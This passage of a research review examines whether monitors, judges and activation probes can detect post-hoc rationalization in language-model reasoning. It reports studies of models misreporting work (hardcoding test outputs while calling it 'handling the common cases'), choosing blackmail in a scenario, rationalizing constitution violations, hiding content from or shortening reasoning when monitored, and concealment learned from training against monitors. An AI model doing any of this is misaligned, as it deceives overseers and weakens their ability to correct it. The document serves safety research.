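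When the favoured answer is correct, rationalized reasoning may have no missing steps. In one of the audit's hinted traces, Llama first got an algebra problem wrong. After a hint at the right answer, it wrote a coherent derivation of that answer and didn't mention the hint.

### Do concessions show an open mind?

Most of the evidence on concessions comes from people and concerns whether concessions persuade. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a point to a reply that persuades them. The researchers compared replies that earned a point with replies on similar topics that did not. They looked for concessions, where a writer agrees with another user's point and then argues against it, as in "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides".

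Across three hand-labelled samples, the researchers found 262 such concessions in winning arguments and 314 in losing ones. Winning arguments contained 45% of the concessions and 42% of all uses of the four words the researchers searched for ("but", "though", "however" and "while"). Relative to the use of those words, concessions were therefore about equally common on both sides. In one sample, however, they were significantly less common in winning arguments.

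Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions have become routine on a forum whose rules require courtesy and an open mind, so readers pay them little attention. The same could be true of a model that has learned to acknowledge the other side in every answer. But an argument's success doesn't show whether its author was sincere, because a writer can lose after weighing every objection honestly or win with one raised only for show.

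Concessions are also hard to count consistently. Five crowd workers labelled each example, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31 in one sample and 0.22 in another). The researchers' best program reached an F1 of 0.46 on unseen examples. Deciding whether a concession is hollow would also require judging whether the writer answered the objection.

None of the studies cited here directly tests whether hollow concessions are more common in rationalized traces than in faithful ones.

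Macar and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer, because it tests whether objections affect what a model decides. In a fictional scenario, models could blackmail someone by threatening to expose a secret. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into the reasoning. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or took them from other traces. They got others by having the model continue repeatedly from the same point until it produced a suitable sentence.

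Handwritten objections had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The models' own objections had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail in some cases, so an objection in a trace can change what a model does. But after 21% of the models' own objections, the model's next few words were an acknowledgment that left the plan unchanged, much like a hollow concession.

However, the text just after an objection did not reliably indicate its effect on the final decision. A change of plan followed 65% of handwritten objections and 67% of the models' own, yet the handwritten ones did much less to change the final decision.

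## Can a model that reads the whole text do better than a list of cues?

Deciding whether an objection received a proper answer takes a reader who can follow the argument, and another language model can be that reader. A monitor usually works like this:

1. A program assembles a prompt for the monitor. It can include the first model's instructions, the user's question, the reasoning, the answer, and any actions the model took.
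2. The prompt tells the monitor what to look for.
3. The monitor returns a verdict or a score, often after some reasoning of its own.
4. The program compares the score with a cut-off, then lets the answer through, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions that monitors can look for things such as mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.

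Counting words can't show what was left out of the recommendation to hold the charity dinner in the barn. A monitor that also has the user's question can detect that the trace never mentions the town hall's size, and infer that a good argument had to account for last year's 85 guests. It also has the information that the charity's chair loves the barn.

The chair's opinion is useful evidence, but it comes from the prompt rather than the wording of the reasoning. A monitor with data on how often such remarks change a model's answer could estimate how likely this one was to have mattered without reading the reasoning. A monitor that sees the whole prompt may therefore do well even if the reasoning adds little. To find out how much the reasoning adds, researchers have to run the monitor with and without it.

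A monitor's performance also depends on its task. It can often determine from the material it is given whether a step follows or whether an answer breaks a rule. But it has to infer whether the reasoning produced the answer, because that depends on how the other model actually reached it.

### A judge that knows the rules

Howe and Carroll trained known habits into their models. In one setting, they rewarded Llama 3 8B for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded a preference for safe options, risky options, smaller payoffs now, or larger payoffs later. They then gave each model instructions, which they call a constitution, to do the opposite of what it had learned, and tested it on about 60 new questions.

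As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and reinterpreted it more in their reasoning. For example, one constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model took the immediate payoff, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year".

In the four preference settings, the prompt asked the model what it thought the right response was before it worked through the constitution. This order encourages the model to defend its first answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could see the constitution from the start, so it was already clear that its answer would have to fit. When they told the models to follow the constitution directly, the models complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

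To measure motivated reasoning, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a judge, after two other models refused to score most of the harmful material. They gave the judge the constitution, the user's request and the reasoning, with a prompt that explained motivated reasoning and listed signs of it, such as logical jumps and vague statements. The judge scored each trace from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

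One of the researchers scored 50 traces on the same scale, all from late in the training of a single model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs but was instructed to prefer later ones. The researcher's score matched the judge model's in 27 cases and was within a point of it in 46. In one case, one gave a 1 and the other a 5. When scores of 3 and above were counted as motivated, the kappa was 0.80. Llama 3 8B was a much worse judge, and the researchers disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

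So a capable model can apply this definition much as one informed person does. But the person couldn't see inside the model either, and both could compare the reasoning with the constitution. The judge's scores rose as compliance fell, which would happen if the judge recognised motivated reasoning or if it gave high scores to any trace that argued for breaking the rules. Testing the judge on traces in which the model breaks the same rules because it honestly misread them would help to separate these explanations.

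The score also wasn't meant to detect post-hoc rationalization. Howe and Carroll note that a model could write careful, unbiased reasoning unrelated to its actual computation. A judge following their definition should give such a trace a 1, and should give the same score to a sound derivation that a model wrote because a hint had already supplied the answer.

### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

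Howe and Carroll also tested whether motivated reasoning could mislead a monitor with a more practical job. They gave an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct the constitution and the final response, with and without the reasoning, and asked whether the response kept to the spirit of the constitution. They then counted the violations that the monitor caught without the reasoning but missed with it. This count grew over training in all five settings.

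That count grew partly because the models broke the constitution more often as training went on, which gave the monitor more violations to misjudge. If reading the reasoning changed the monitor's verdict from correct to wrong in one violation out of five throughout training, the count would rise from 2 to 10 as violations rose from 10 to 50. Some reversals may also be chance, because almost any change to a prompt can change a weak model's verdict. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning. The experiment is decent evidence that reasoning can change a small monitor's verdict from correct to wrong, but weaker evidence that the reasoning became more persuasive with training.

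The larger Gemini model was much harder to mislead. The reasoning changed the model's verdict in this way in only 0 to 2 of 60 cases, no matter how long the training lasted.

Checking every response with a large model is slow and expensive, and Howe and Carroll say that developers commonly use small monitors. A small monitor could pass uncertain cases to a larger one, but it wouldn't pass on cases where the reasoning had led it to a confident wrong judgment. The Gemini model was also reading reasoning from a much weaker model, so the experiment can't show how well it would handle motivated reasoning from a model as capable as itself.

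### Finding a step that doesn't follow

Howe and Carroll told their judge to look for logical jumps. It is easier to test how well models find such jumps, because a researcher can insert one and know where it is. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) began with 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. The solutions had 8 to 30 steps, typically 13. Another model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

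In the first test, a judge read the solution up to and including the altered step and assessed whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, it read the whole altered solution and had to identify the wrong step or report that there was none. The researchers repeated both tests on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms. Each likelihood ratio below is the share of altered material that a judge flagged divided by the share of unaltered material that it flagged.

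| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step at a time** | | | |
| Altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Correct steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.3 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| **Whole solution** | | | |
| Altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Correct solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
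| Right step identified | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

When they assess single steps, the judges provide stronger evidence than any word count described so far for models, though only of a bad step, not of rationalization. They lose most of this advantage when they read a whole solution. If one solution in five contained a bad step, a flag from o4-mini would raise the probability that a given solution contained one from 20% to about 37%.

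A longer text gives a judge more chances to flag something harmless. If o4-mini had raised false alarms independently on 10.4% of the steps in a 13-step solution, it would have flagged about three-quarters of the correct solutions. It flagged 40%, fewer than its single-step results would predict. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining judges could catch more than 98% of the altered steps, but a rule that flags a step whenever any judge does would also include all three judges' false alarms.

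The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. Mittal and Arike attribute this to symbols giving the judge something definite to check against the earlier text, whereas a claim in ordinary words only has to sound plausible. If so, judges will probably do worse on a trace about phone contracts or history, where nearly everything is in words, but *C2-Faith* doesn't test this because it covers only mathematics.

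### Finding a step that isn't there

The judges were worse at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps and asked each judge to score the remaining text for completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, a 13-step solution loses six steps. Each judge's average score for solutions with this share deleted was still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, when shown the deleted steps to provide a reference score, gave an average of 2.2.

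The judges also had trouble telling more complete solutions from less complete ones. When 70% of the middle steps were missing, the correlation between their scores and the reference was at most 0.33. When 10% were missing, DeepSeek's scores had no correlation with the reference.

Mittal and Arike conclude that the judges wrongly rate smooth text as complete. Some of the judges' leniency may be reasonable, since a reader can often fill in a line of routine algebra, and a model produced the reference scores too. A finer scale might help, as might a better prompt, since the researchers tried only one per task. Even so, the result suggests that model judges may miss rationalization that shows up as gaps in the reasoning.

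None of the damaged solutions was a rationalization. Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that an argument is sound and complete, not that it matches the computation behind it. Their results show limits on how well a judge can use missing or broken steps as a cue, but not how informative those steps would be to a perfect judge.

### Suspicious words beside a causal test

A natural next experiment would score the text of each trace for suspicious features, test separately whether the answer depended on that trace, and compare the results. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026), a small pilot study, includes both the scoring and the test.

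Their text score runs from 0 to 100. It combines a search for phrases in 19 categories, such as planning to deceive or hiding a goal, with measures of how well the reasoning fits the question and how formulaic it is. Warning the model that someone would inspect its reasoning raised the score by an average of 5.1 points compared with ordinary prompts. But the warning prompts also told the model to write about evaluators and strategy, so the phrase search was partly finding words the researchers had requested.

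For the causal test, they had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, process each question with written reasoning and without it. They then replaced the model's internal activity at the words of the reasoning with activity from the run that had none, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. Call this fall D. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random words outside the reasoning. The measure of dependence is

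influence = max(0, D(reasoning) − D(control)) / (D(reasoning) + D(control)).

It is 1 if only the reasoning matters and 0 if the reasoning matters no more than other text.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied the test to eight items. Both question-answering items scored 0. Two logic problems scored 0.37 and 0.56, and the third scored 0. The three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13. The researchers conclude that the model often answers without using its written reasoning, and that suspicious or long text is a misleading guide to whether the model used it.

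A score of 0 doesn't always mean that the reasoning had no effect. If replacing the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 2 and replacing random words also lowers it by 2, the influence is 0. Something like this may have happened with two of the items that scored 0, where the control replacements lowered the log-probability a lot. The averages also hide variation between the model's layers. Two of the arithmetic problems reached the maximum score of 1 in some layers.

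The larger problem is that the study didn't measure text scores and causal scores on the same traces. The text scores came from a model accessed through a commercial-style chat interface, and the causal scores came from the small Qwen model on other prompts, so nobody can check whether the suspicious traces were the ones that made no difference to the answer. The study describes a sensible way to test surface cues but hasn't yet carried it out.

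### Tests with a known cause

OpenAI has tested monitors on a wider range of tasks, using GPT-5 Thinking as one of the monitors. Its December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, has three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the model's input, as a hint does, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect from the reasoning.
- Process tests use problems with known solutions and check whether the model took a valid route to the answer.
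- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated to make a program pass its tests.

The paper scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of positive cases flagged × share of negative cases left alone.

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. On this scale, o4-mini would score 0.82 on single steps in *C2-Faith* and 0.56 on whole solutions. Unlike F1, this score doesn't depend on how common positive cases are.

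OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a summary of the same research, reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs. Monitoring also tends to be easier when the model thinks for longer.

The intervention tests come closest to testing for post-hoc rationalization, because the right verdict depends on a cause that the researchers planted. As in hint tests, though, some answers change by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data along with a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by this noise. A monitor may also score high because the model mentioned the influence. A high score is evidence that wording reveals rationalization only if the monitor inferred an unstated influence from the way the model argued.

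### Visible misconduct and hidden reasons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 to the studies that had found reasoning unfaithful. It argued that reasoning can be informative even when it is not faithful.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It finds the expected outputs, copies them into the program, and writes in its reasoning trace that it is "handling the common cases". The trace is unfaithful because it misdescribes the model's purpose. But the trace also shows the copying, so a monitor can flag it without relying on the explanation.

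Recent incidents support METR's argument. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that when AI systems hacked other companies, they left a good deal of evidence in their reasoning traces and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also favours reading the reasoning, but accepts that some misbehaviour will get through.

A monitor's success at detecting hacking or cheating is weak evidence that it can detect rationalization. When the brother's remark decides which phone deal a model recommends, the trace contains no bad act or false sum for a monitor to find. A monitor that can see the remark may suspect that it influenced the answer, but it would have the same grounds for suspicion if the model had ignored the remark and relied on the totals.

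Some of what a monitor would need to know isn't in the text. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning traces from nine open models. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal activity already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. When they didn't, the most common pattern was that the internal signal had stopped changing while the written deliberation continued. The measure is rough, because a trace counts as having reached the correct answer even if it only lists that answer among the options. But it suggests that even a very attentive reader would often misjudge when the model settled on its answer.

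### Problems solved without writing

Monitoring has worked partly because models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, but that need is weakening. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

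A model with this ability may still work problems out on the page when it has the chance, but a reader can no longer assume that it had to. When an older model wrote a long solution to a 20-minute problem, the difficulty was a reason to think that the writing helped it find the answer. GPT-6 Astra could write the same solution after it had already found the answer.

The institute also explicitly instructed models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.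 The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), OpenAI similarly acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. Shorter reasoning would contain fewer hedges and second thoughts in total, however the model reached its answer.

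OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two indirect measures to find out what drives the trend. The first is how much a model can do without written reasoning, which improves as the model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some design changes. The second is how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects these two abilities to make more capable models harder to monitor.

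Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more post-training. The later result shows that post-training can also improve their control, so the details of the training evidently matter.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor looks for. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from Google that suggests this.

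Training can also make reasoning more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor during training. Informativeness is measured as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method helped with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without that problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

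A model can earn this reward with rationalizations too. From a one-sided case for the phone contract, a reader can predict that the answer will be "contract", whether the model chose it because of the totals or the brother's remark. But Bakker and Anwar also found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what faithfulness requires.

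## What do tests that look past the text find?

When a monitor misses a rationalization, either the wording contained no sign of it or the monitor overlooked the sign. Researchers can investigate this by probing the model's internal activations on the same traces.

### A probe against a reader

Mirtaheri and Belkin made this comparison with three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, on general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag, or an earlier reply that the model had supposedly given. The earlier reply changed the most answers and the metadata tag the fewest.

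When a model gives the hinted answer, a detector has to determine from the hinted run alone whether the hint changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed traces that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not filter traces that followed a supposed earlier reply, so some of those traces may mention that reply openly.

The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the hinted question, the whole trace, the answer and a description of the hint, and scored how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. A probe did about as well as the monitor using only activations from just before the reasoning began. A probe that used activations from the end of the reasoning did clearly better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, but only slightly better for Llama.

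Mirtaheri and Belkin plot these AUROCs but don't state their values. They do give a range of 0.65 to 0.82 for a different task, predicting before any reasoning whether the model will change its answer to follow a hint or resist it. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* also reports that probes can do both tasks in Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of this success may come from recognising wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 75% of four-option questions right without a hint, and is equally likely to follow any hint that contradicts its answer. Then 75% of the answers that already agreed with the hint would be right, compared with only about 8% of the answers that the hint changed, because most hints that contradict a usually correct model are wrong. A detector that flagged every wrong answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 without detecting rationalization.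 Both the probes and the monitor could have benefited from this, since the comparison mixes right and wrong answers.

### Was the information missing from the text?

The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the model they were testing, while GPT-5-nano, the monitor, had none. It may therefore have missed signs in the text that a larger or better-trained model would have found. A fairer test would train a text classifier on the same traces as the probes.

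Angdembay and colleagues did this with rationalizations written on request. Their text classifiers stayed near chance, while the probes did better. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* reports a similar result for predicting whether a model's final response will be unsafe. A simple probe did this better than people, capable language models or trained text classifiers could from the text of the reasoning. Both results suggest that some of the information was missing from the wording, or at least very hard for a reader to extract.

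However, a model computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, so anyone with a copy of the model can recompute them. The probe's advantage is therefore information about how this particular model responds to this particular text. A probe can work before the reasoning exists because the question, the hint and the model's habits are already good evidence of whether the hint will succeed. A reader who has never seen the model answer similar questions doesn't know those habits, however carefully they read the trace.

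### Reasoning written for an imposed answer

Researchers can also impose an answer and see what the model writes. Cox and colleagues gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning in cases that ended in "yes" and subtracted the average for cases that ended in "no". The difference is a direction in activation space, and they predicted the answer to a new question from how closely its activations aligned with that direction.

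This simple probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

To impose the opposite answer, they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction while the model wrote, a technique called steering. This changed answers more often than random directions of the same size did. A judge model then looked for false premises and conclusions that did not follow. In a random sample of 200 traces that ended in a wrong answer, it found these faults:

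| Fault | Traces |
|---|---|
| False premise and a conclusion that does not follow | 108 |
| False premise only | 47 |
| Conclusion that does not follow only | 40 |
| Neither | 5 |

When the same judge labeled the sample again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. Strong steering also produced some nonsense, so these shares probably overstate how often a more natural influence would leave visible faults.

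The faults often appear in calm, ordinary prose. In one trace, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In another, the model equated telling on people with whistleblowing and called it commendable. The paper's six sample traces contain no "wait", no concessions and hardly any hedges. But the prompts included four worked examples in a set style, which the models may have copied.

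The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. The trace about limes could then be sincere reasoning followed by a forced answer, rather than a defence of an answer the model already had.

Models trained to reason at length can write very differently under the same kind of pressure. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two such models decide whether to use a software tool. Before the reasoning began, probes of the models' activations predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9. At its strongest, steering the activations reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction, while steering towards an unrelated concept reversed none.

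In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning raised the same problem, continued with "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", and led it to set the volume to 100. The trace contains a second thought, a hedge and an unanswered objection. A reader who expected imposed answers to produce flat, confident prose, as in Cox and colleagues' samples, would have missed this case. Steering also made the reasoning longer in most settings.

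A steered model may write more about a conflict because the steering contradicts the prompt. A hint gives the model a reason to change its answer, so a trace written after a hint may show less conflict.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, extends the finding to models from three families. It reports that activations at the end of each answer option indicate how correct the model judges that option to be. Changing these activations makes the model invent a justification for the option the researchers picked. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

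A model can also neglect an important fact without any hint or steering. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be at the car wash. One trace covered walking speed, weather and effort, but mentioned only briefly that the car might already be parked nearby. This resembles a hollow concession, but the model may simply have failed to see why the car's location mattered.

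### When the answer is not settled early

Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Their probe predicted answers well only for anachronisms, and steering worked no better than a random push. They suggest that such models decide more in the written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues' results on hard science questions also suggest that answers form gradually.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, activations predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline did. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, then rose to 0.976 at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), a study mainly of maths problems, reports that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early.

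How much a model relies on its reasoning also depends on its training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on tasks where reasoning helps little. Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's reasoning traces, changed their answer in 65% of cases. The rate was 25% for models trained only to follow instructions and 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

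They also tracked each model's confidence when a hint had changed its answer. In some distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer rose during the reasoning even when the trace never acknowledged the hint. In the reasoning models, confidence in that answer was high from the start, even when the trace attributed the answer to the hint. A detector of early commitment would therefore flag some traces that disclose the hint's influence and could miss some that omit it.

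### What a probe can mistake for a decision

A probe may detect the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained at the same points to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing.

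Qwen3-8B showed the opposite result on general-knowledge questions. Its final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention, even before it had mentioned any. The two experiments differed in so many ways that Han and colleagues can't explain the reversal. Their warning applies mainly to claims about when a model decided. It matters less for Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison, because the model is about to give the hinted answer in both kinds of trace.

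Information in the activations may also have no effect on the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin could identify the hinted option from Qwen's and Gemma's activations at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time, even when the model had resisted the hint. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read from a model's activations whether a sum involved carrying a 1. But swapping activations between sums with opposite carries produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases. Dalton notes that the swapping method could be at fault.

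Failing to read a model's answer from its activations is also weak evidence. Jo used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For 16 traces that recommended walking, it was right about 2 when asked what answer the other model would give, and about 11 when asked whether that model would say walk or drive. The activations were the same for both questions.

### Asking again

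Someone who suspects that the brother's remark decided which phone deal a model recommended can delete the remark and ask again. This requires neither labelled examples nor access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it). The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the remark raises the share of runs that recommend the contract from 10% to 50%, about 20 runs with the remark and 20 without should usually reveal the effect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 of each.

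Reversing the question doesn't require a prior guess about what biased the answer, and Arcuschin and colleagues used only ten runs in each direction. But many questions have no natural reverse, and swapping the order of the contract and the handset would reveal only a preference for whichever comes first.

Another test stops the model early and makes it answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) measures how much reasoning a model needs before its forced answers match its final one. It reports that models given a hint can settle on an answer at once, while honest reasoning usually takes longer. Visible reversals distinguished the two little better than chance (AUROC 0.520). The test requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from it, which many commercial services don't offer.

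Tests that instead corrupt the reasoning can overstate how much a model depends on it. Garcia found that errors in the last third of a worked solution lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the line that stated the answer, the errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so much of the apparent dependence on reasoning came from copying the stated answer.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
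|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | The text, and preferably the prompt | Faults in the written argument | Influences that don't affect the wording |
| Probing activations | The weights and labelled traces from the same model | How closely one trace resembles known cases | Whether the model used the information detected |
| Forcing early answers | The raw trace and control over how it continues | When the answer stopped changing | Why the model chose that answer |
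| Asking without the hint | Repeated runs and a suspected influence | Whether the influence changes answers to that question | Influences that nobody thought to remove |
| Reversing the question | Repeated runs and a question with a clear opposite | A preference that ignores the facts | Which individual traces the preference affected |

A probe's main advantage over asking again is that, once trained, it can assess a single trace with little compute. But Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled their training data by asking each question again without the hint, so any errors in that test went into the training data, including answers that changed for reasons other than what the hint said. They also trained the probes on hints planted in multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that the probes would detect the influence of a brother's remark about a phone.
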